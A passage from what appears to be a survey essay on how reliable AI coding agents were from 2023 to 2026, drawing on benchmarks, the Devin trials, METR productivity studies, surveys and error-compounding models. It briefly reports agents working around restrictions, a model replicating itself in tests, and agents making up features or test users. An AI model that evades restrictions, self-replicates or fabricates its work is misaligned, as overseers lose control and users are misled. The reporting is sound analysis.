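The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code in response to a reviewer's comments, so the models may have been able to write acceptable code. Still, the result means that an agent that scores 60% on Verified will not necessarily resolve 60% of a project's issues.

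A newer benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), builds some of the maintainers' standards into its grading. Working engineers wrote its 100 new tasks, with criteria for faults that would make a maintainer refuse a change. The descriptions are about as long as SWE-bench issues, with a median of 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with about 15 in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, including partial credit, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. Pigott chose the tasks because they were hard for current models, so these scores can't be compared directly with those on Verified. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five of its runs.

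## How practitioners judged reliability

A benchmark like SWE-bench gives the share of tasks that an agent solves. Programmers thinking of handing over their own work want to know this too, but they have no hidden tests to separate good results from bad, so they must check each one themselves. People who tried agents from 2023 on therefore also asked:

- how long they would spend checking and repairing the agent's work
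- what each finished task would cost, counting the failed attempts
- how much the result would change if they ran the same request again
- whether they could undo a mistake.

According to *Updates on 2024/5/17* (2024), a set of published notes, people come to trust an agent by watching it succeed repeatedly, and they give up control over how it does the work. But it is easy to underestimate how much results vary between runs. Twenty successes in a row don't rule out a failure rate of one in seven, because an agent that fails 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing all 20 tasks (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

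### When a 50% success rate saves time

Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Describing it to an agent takes 5 minutes, and the agent succeeds half the time. After a failure, the programmer throws the result away and does the job by hand. If checking takes c minutes, the average time per job is 5 + c + 0.5 × 60, or 35 + c minutes. The agent saves time only if checking takes less than 25 minutes.

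| Time to check the result | Time spent trying to rescue a failure | Average time per job | Compared with 60 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | none | 45 minutes | saves 15 |
| 40 minutes | none | 75 minutes | wastes 15 |
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 65 minutes | wastes 5 |

In the last row, the agent is as good and as easy to check as in the first, but the programmer can't resist trying to fix its failures.

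It also helps to know in advance which jobs will succeed. The programmer would then spend 15 minutes on each of those and 60 on each of the others, which lowers the average from 45 minutes to 37.5. All of this assumes that the check is always correct, and a bug it misses can take far more than an hour to deal with later.

### What people expected in 2023

Rok Strnisa wanted the developer to check only the finished result. That saves the time spent passing error messages back and forth, but the developer still has to do the final check, and a quick look would have missed the two faults in Strnisa's own news summarizer.

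Others thought agents were promising but not ready for everyday use in a business. In June 2023 Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, surveyed the field in *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*. Weng thought a language model could serve as a "powerful general problem solver", but described Auto-GPT, gpt-engineer and BabyAGI as proof-of-concept demos. Han Xiao had more practical doubts about Auto-GPT, mainly about its cost.

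Sweep's founders, Zeng and Lu, chose to build a narrow agent that made small changes for a person to approve. A reviewer can read a change of 50 lines in a few minutes, so c stays low even if many attempts fail. Weng's survey describes another way to narrow the model's job, called LLM+P. The model translates a problem into a formal language, an ordinary planning program works out the steps, and the model translates the plan back. Weng pointed out that this requires a suitable planner and a formal description of the subject, which are common in some kinds of robotics but rare elsewhere.

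These positions conflict less than they seem to. Strnisa described the direction the work should take, Weng and Xiao described its state at the time, and Zeng and Lu described what they could sell in the meantime.

### How much correction GPT-4's code needed

One of the first measurements came from researchers who wanted code for their own work. In *AI-Assisted Coding* (April 2023), Poldrack, Lu and Beguš gave GPT-4 a set of 32 data-science problems through ChatGPT. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, looked at the code and asked for corrections, giving up on a problem after about five minutes. In an agent, the scaffold does this work. GPT-4 solved 12 of the problems (37.5%) on the first prompt and 23 (72%) with corrections. Calls to outdated functions were a common fault.

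Some of the errors were hard to see. One request was for a hurdle model, a statistical method for counts that include many zeros, such as visits to a doctor in a year. The method models whether the count is zero and how large it is if not, and fits both parts together. GPT-4 fitted them separately and combined the predictions. The result matched the test data nearly as well as a correct program, so someone who did not know the method would probably have accepted it.

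Poldrack and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 scientific programs along with tests for them. 97 ran without failing, but only 45 passed their own tests. In 47 cases, the program produced a different value from the one its test specified, and the researchers could not tell without further debugging whether the program or the test was wrong. They also noted that GPT-4 presents its answers the same way however well supported they are, so its tone doesn't help a reviewer find errors.

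Poldrack alone decided what counted as solved. The team called its results a lower bound because its prompts were probably not the best possible, and it concluded that people had to stay involved to make sure the code was right.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

By late 2024 anyone could subscribe to Devin, Cognition's software agent. Three people at the research company Answer.AI used it for a month and recorded every task. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports that of 20 tasks, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive.

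That is a 15% success rate, close to the 13.86% Cognition had published for SWE-bench, but the tasks were quite different and Cognition had since had months to improve the product. With only 20 tasks, the true rate could be from about 3% to 38%.

The first task went very well. Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet. It read the documentation for both services and guided the user through Google's menus. The task took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time.

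Later tasks went wrong in ways that wasted a lot of time. The team asked Devin to put several apps into a single deployment on Railway, which Railway does not support. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The last row of the table above shows the same problem on a smaller scale. A colour theme for a web page looked finished until someone tried to change it and found that the colours came from the default theme.

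Husain and colleagues were more troubled by the lack of a pattern in Devin's failures than by the failures themselves, because tasks that resembled its early successes also failed. Johno Whitaker concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he could do them faster by hand, and that Devin would probably fail at larger ones. The team preferred Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, where they could correct the work one step at a time.

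A programmer at the AI company Liquid AI had the same first impression but later revised it. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes ten tasks on the company's chat application, which cost $212 in total. One succeeded completely and one partly. The complete success was the simplest task, and the programmer merged its code without changes. Liquid AI still kept its subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the programmer expects Devin to complete 30–50% of a job and splits complicated functions into smaller ones that are easier to test. Some of the improvement therefore came from the user learning what to ask for and when to take over.

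### Is an agent like a junior developer?

Sweep and smol developer were both advertised as junior developers, and people kept making the comparison. Every's *Coding With Devin* (2024) introduced Devin like a newly hired engineer, with access to the company's GitHub account, and asked whether it was an employee or a tool.

The comparison suggests a sensible way to supervise an agent, which is to assign small jobs, describe them clearly, and review the code before merging it. It is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Someone who can connect two unfamiliar services from their documentation can normally also collect an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, but Devin managed the first and got stuck on the second. A manager can infer a person's general level of skill from a few jobs, but Answer.AI's results show that this inference can fail badly with an agent.

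A junior developer who spent a morning on the Railway task would probably have asked whether it was possible. New employees also remember what a reviewer told them last week, which many agents in 2023 could not do.

In other ways the comparison underrates agents. A manager can have agents make ten attempts at the same problem and discard nine of them. Asking this of people would waste their time and could hurt their feelings, but with agents it may be the best strategy if the results can be checked quickly.

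### METR's randomized trial

Answer.AI knew how long its failures took, but not how long the same tasks would have taken without Devin. METR, the former ARC Evals, measured that difference in a randomized trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the projects they worked on. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The trial went like this:

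1. Each programmer listed real issues to work on, usually of up to two hours, and forecast the time each would take with and without AI.
2. In effect, a coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on that issue. Those who could were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
3. The programmer finished the issue, opened a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time.

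The researchers defined the effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus 1. Across 246 issues, the result was +0.19, meaning the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The practitioners expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Their work actually took about 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

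To find out why, Becker and colleagues went through screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, or about 11 of those 119 minutes.

The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards, so the AI could do little that they could not do quickly themselves. The researchers did not expect the result to hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. It also concerns programmers who worked alongside the AI, not ones who left an agent alone with a task. Still, if experienced programmers can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points, a user's feeling that an agent saves time is weak evidence without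 a measurement.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that, unexpectedly, more programmers now declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten people who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated that AI shortened tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

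Both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, and another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context.

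Surveys give much larger numbers. In early 2026 METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their own gains, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because they used AI for extra jobs that were quick but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the published work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

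METR's newest study design does not require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the study compared only these two models on one task, it cannot show how either compares with working without AI.

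Faster coding can also shift work to someone else. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 companies and found that agents raised coding productivity, but the companies' output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the example of the 60-minute job, the programmer may save 15 minutes while a colleague spends 40 checking the result.

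### Trust fell while use rose

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its yearly survey since 2023.

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 27% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 31% | 46% |

The 2023 trust figure is the sum of the 3% who trusted the tools highly and the 39% who trusted them somewhat, both from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023). The 2023 distrust figure comes from Wright (2023), in *Developers*, and the 2024 trust figure from VentureBeat (2024). The use figures are from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026).

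People used the tools more even as they trusted them less. Those who use a tool every day see more of its mistakes, and they can keep using it as long as they catch them. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 45% of respondents complained that debugging AI-written code takes a lot of time, while 69% of those who had used agents at work said their productivity had risen. METR's trial is a reason to treat the productivity figure with caution.

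Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output and described this as a huge increase from 31%. The two figures aren't comparable because the answer options had changed. Most of the 87% attached a condition. The largest group, 48% of all respondents, trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. The new question is better because it covers checking, which determines whether an unreliable agent is worth using.

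### Agents without supervision in 2026

Opinion of what agents could do on their own rose sharply around the start of 2026. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy had called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026, he wrote that Claude and Codex had become markedly more coherent around December and had changed software engineering.

Most programmers still supervised agents. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 59% of the 1,100 respondents to a smaller Stack Overflow survey in spring 2026 used agents, up from 31% a year earlier. MSP Channel's *AI agents in the workplace* reports that 63% rarely or never let an agent finish a task without human oversight.

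Companies that had already deployed autonomous agents were more willing to trust them, but this willingness declined. Plumb (2026) reports in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* that in August, 56% of these companies either let agents make certain changes to live systems after only automatic checks or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may partly reflect who answered, but Plumb also points to gaps in the systems that companies use to judge agents' reliability.

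Leaving an agent unsupervised is easiest to justify when people can discard its work. If it runs overnight on a separate branch, the worst likely result is a wasted fee and an unwanted pull request. If it changes a live system, any error the automatic checks miss can do damage. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, so a company that relies on similar tests needs a quick way to undo a bad change.

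## What limited the 2023 agents: the model, the tools or the loop

When an agent failed in 2023, the cause could be the language model, the tools it had for acting on a computer, or the loop, which determined what the model saw next and when the run ended. The experiments differed in all three, and also in the tasks they gave the agents. The table compares the experiments by task size, the information an agent got about its mistakes, the human approval it needed, and whether anyone could undo the result.

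| Case | Typical task | Feedback | Human approval | Could someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | Repair one short script | Crash messages, but nothing about wrong output | Optional | Only with a copy of the original file |
| Code Interpreter | One chart or calculation | Results and errors from running code | The user judged the result | Yes, it worked on copies |
| Auto-GPT | Any goal, often dozens of steps | Command results, web pages and its own self-criticism | Every command, unless the user loosened this | Not always, for example after a tweet |
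| ChatDev and MetaGPT | A new program of about 150 lines | Crashes, the model's own tests or comments from other roles | None before the program was complete | Yes, by deleting the folder |
| Sweep | A change of up to 150 lines | The project's checks and reviewers' comments | Before merging | Yes, through Git |
| E2B and DevOpsGPT | Build a web service and put it online | Tests before release, little known about checks afterwards | DevOpsGPT listed none for the release itself | Only partly, since data and payments may be lost |
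| ARC Evals | From a single lookup to setting up a cloud server | Command results and web pages | Overseers prevented harm but gave no help | Mostly, since the agents could not email outsiders |
| SWE-bench in 2023 | One issue in a large project | None, since the model wrote one patch and could not run it | None | Yes, the tests ran on a copy |

Approval and undo limited the damage from failures but did little to prevent them. Avram Piltch approved one Auto-GPT command after another and still got a privacy policy that contradicted the instructions. Task size and feedback quality correlated more closely with the results. ARC Evals' agents completed only four short tasks, and Auto-GPT's clearest success with code came when a failed test exposed a misspelled word. But the longest tasks, such as Auto-GPT's open-ended goals, often had the poorest feedback, so it is unclear from the table which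 factor mattered more.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, it completes 77% of 5-step tasks, 36% of 20-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks. To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, it would need a p of about 0.995. An agent can therefore look competent in a short demonstration and still fail at most longer tasks.

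The assumptions that errors are independent and final do not fit the 2023 agents well. After Dan Corin's investment agent chose "do_nothing" once, it was more likely to choose it again. Many errors could also be corrected. For example, Wolverine's faulty first repair caused a crash, which GPT-4 then fixed.

To add recovery to the calculation, let r be the chance that the agent notices and repairs a mistake, and d the chance that it breaks a correct step by trying to repair it. The chance that a step ends up right is then p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r. The table uses p = 0.95 throughout.

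| Mistakes repaired (r) | Correct steps broken (d) | Step ends up right | 20-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 0% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 78% | 0% | 98.9% | 80% |
| 78% | 5% | 94.2% | 30% |

The 78% was measured on the single agent in Lucchiari Hartz's thesis, which recovered from 28 of its 36 command errors. At that rate, the chance of finishing 20 steps more than doubles. But if the agent also breaks one correct step in twenty, the repairs do more harm than good. This happened to Reflexion on MBPP, where GPT-4's unreliable tests led it to try to fix correct programs.

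The three explanations overlap. The value of p depends mostly on the model, but r and d also depend on whether the tools reveal a mistake and whether the loop gives the model a chance to correct it. For some steps, such as deleting a database with no backup, r is close to zero whatever the model.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It doesn't count steps, because one agent may need three commands for something another does in one. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

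Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. One takes 3 seconds and asks which of four files is a shell script. Finding a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. They calculated the horizon like this:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without such times, the researchers estimate t.
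2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve, in which the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the time horizon, because the chance is one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes on these tasks, and about four on the larger set that METR has used since January 2026. On the larger set, it reached 80% success only on tasks of up to 37 seconds. Those two points give a β of about 0.74, so the curve predicts that GPT-4 would complete about 12% of one-hour tasks. That is a poor rate for anyone who needs the work done, but someone who tried nine unrelated one-hour tasks would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success to film.

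METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a five-minute horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can work, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Difficulty is measured by how long the task takes people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, GPT-4's five-minute task might take a maintainer less than a minute.

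### How firm is GPT-4's four minutes?

The human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. GPT-4's horizon could then be anywhere from under two minutes to about nine. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling rate, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

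The four-minute figure is also hard to interpret because METR's curve assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

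GPT-4's horizon falls within the flat stretch. A modest improvement in the model or the tools around it could therefore have moved the horizon from 4 minutes to 15 or more without making GPT-4 a much better programmer. Moving from half an hour to an afternoon's work required real progress. Many of the jobs people gave agents in 2023, such as writing and deploying a whole application, would have taken a programmer at least that long.

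### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

If pⁿ were right, an agent's success rate would halve each time a task grew longer by one horizon. GPT-4's horizon is four minutes, so a one-hour task is fifteen horizons long, and GPT-4 would complete about 0.003% of such tasks. METR's curve predicts 12%. Success evidently falls far more slowly with task length than pⁿ implies.

It is unclear whether agents recover from most errors, or whether the risk of failure drops once they are well into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord first found that a constant risk per minute explained METR's data well, then decided in 2026 that the risk declines as a task goes on.

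Zhao shows that METR's curve cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 80% in the other half. If every task takes 20 steps, it completes 41% of them. If every task takes 40 steps, it still completes 33%, because it fails nearly all the hard tasks within the first 20 steps and completes most of the easy ones. Its chance of error at each step stays constant within a task, but averaging across tasks makes it seem to get more reliable.

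Running the same task several times helps to tell these cases apart. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent's successes would be scattered among them, but if their difficulty varied widely, it would complete the same ones every time. METR reports both patterns for GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours. GPT-5 always completes about a third of the tasks near that length, always fails another third, and gets varying results on the rest.

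For five leading models in METR's original data, Zhao finds that repeated runs agree too often for the average risk of failure to be constant or falling. The risk may rise during a task, or the time a task takes a human may be only a rough measure of how hard it is for an AI. The result depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and it is less clear with METR's larger set of tasks. A better experiment would give agents shorter and longer versions of the same task.

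The 2023 agents may have scored low on long tasks either because they kept making small, random mistakes or because they could not do certain things at all. One way to find out which is to read what they did.

### What changed when the models improved

Kwa and colleagues read and classified failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a newer OpenAI model:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
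|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up or stopping too early | 8 | 16 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition, which reviewers of Auto-GPT had complained about, caused 39% of GPT-4's failures but only 6% of o1's. The other causes did not become rarer, but o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The better model may not explain the whole drop in repetition, because METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model. The sample is also small, but a drop from 12 repetition failures to 2 is unlikely to be chance.

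Tests outside METR suggest the same. MetaGPT did better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and a newer version of Claude Opus replicated itself far more often than an older one. Persistence has created a different problem. The agents of 2023 got stuck at restrictions, but those of 2026 sometimes work around them, as Anthropic reported of Claude in October.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that length has doubled about nine times since GPT-4.

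The exact length is less certain than the direction. Before the update, which added longer tasks, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One reason is that, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests that the models do this work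 well. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The difference may come from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns a reward for success, works best when a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to look for relevant information unprompted.

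Work inside companies seems to be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons measured on real work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR measured self-contained tasks with clear instructions, so these figures don't contradict its results, but they suggest that its working-week horizon shouldn't be applied to an ordinary job.

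### What better tools could do for GPT-4

The best evidence about tools comes from experiments that changed them and kept the model the same. GPT-4 Turbo solved more tasks with SWE-agent's special commands than with a plain shell. It also solved three times as many of Aider's harder tasks when it could write its edits as unified diffs. In both cases, it had often identified the needed change but failed to express it in a form the scaffold could use.

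Poor tools explain less about the failures of general-purpose agents. Auto-GPT could already run Python, and Broadley's agent completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, with simpler tools. These agents lacked a reliable way to discover their mistakes. Piltch's agent invented test users, and no extra command would have revealed that they did not exist unless the model used it to check.

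OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Lite give a rough idea of how far better tools and loops could take GPT-4. Together, they raised its score tenfold, but even the best scaffold (the combination of tools and loop) left more than 70% of the tasks unsolved. No scaffold brought GPT-4 close to the scores newer models have reached on SWE-bench Verified, even allowing for the answers those models had memorized.

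### The plain loop returns

The loop itself was probably not the main problem, since developers have not had to replace it. OpenAI's Codex still uses the basic cycle of ReAct, and programmers have returned to something that looks much like Auto-GPT's continuous mode.

The programmer Geoffrey Huntley described the "Ralph loop" in 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, it is one line of shell code that repeatedly starts a new coding agent session with the same written instructions. In each session, the agent reads the instructions and the current state of the project, does a piece of the work, runs the tests and commits the result. The loop became popular around the beginning of 2026. Codex later got a similar feature in its /goal command, which keeps the agent working until it judges that it has reached the user's goal.

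This method has since come back into use, which is good evidence that repetition without human intervention did not by itself make the agents fail. In the loop, GPT-4 often repeated the same mistake from one round to the next, while a stronger model is more likely to detect the error and try something else.

But the Ralph loop also avoids two faults in Auto-GPT's design. It starts each session with a nearly empty context window and keeps its record in files and commits, where the next session can find it, rather than carrying a growing history until the prompt is full. And in a project with good tests, it gets feedback from running the code rather than from self-criticism. So a plain loop can work, but the loops used in 2023 may still have limited those agents.

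Experiments that kept the model fixed confirm that those loops had faults. Cemri and colleagues got more correct programs from ChatDev by changing its instructions or how its runs ended. The evidence for the Ralph loop is weaker, since it consists mostly of reports from people who like using it. The /goal command keeps one of Auto-GPT's weaknesses, because the model still decides when the work is finished.

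The comparisons suggest that the model set the upper limit on what the 2023 agents could do, and that tools and loops often kept them well below it. Their relative importance depended on the task. When an agent edited an existing file, the format of the edits could matter more than switching to a newer model. Changing the tools would probably have made little difference for an open-ended goal with no test of success.

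### An experiment that is becoming impossible

The most direct test would be to run the original GPT-4 in a 2026 scaffold and see how many of its old failures disappear. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4's removal from its API for October 2026 and never released the model's weights. Researchers who no longer have access can only use a substitute, as Kwa and colleagues did for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When METR (2026) moved to its larger set of tasks, it remeasured only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

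Someone could still run the reverse experiment by connecting a current model to Auto-GPT's original code and Willison's short scaffold. Both are public and would need small changes to the code that calls the model. If the current model succeeded where GPT-4 had kept repeating itself without making progress, the old loop would have been good enough for a better model. Failure in the same places would suggest that the design was more to blame.
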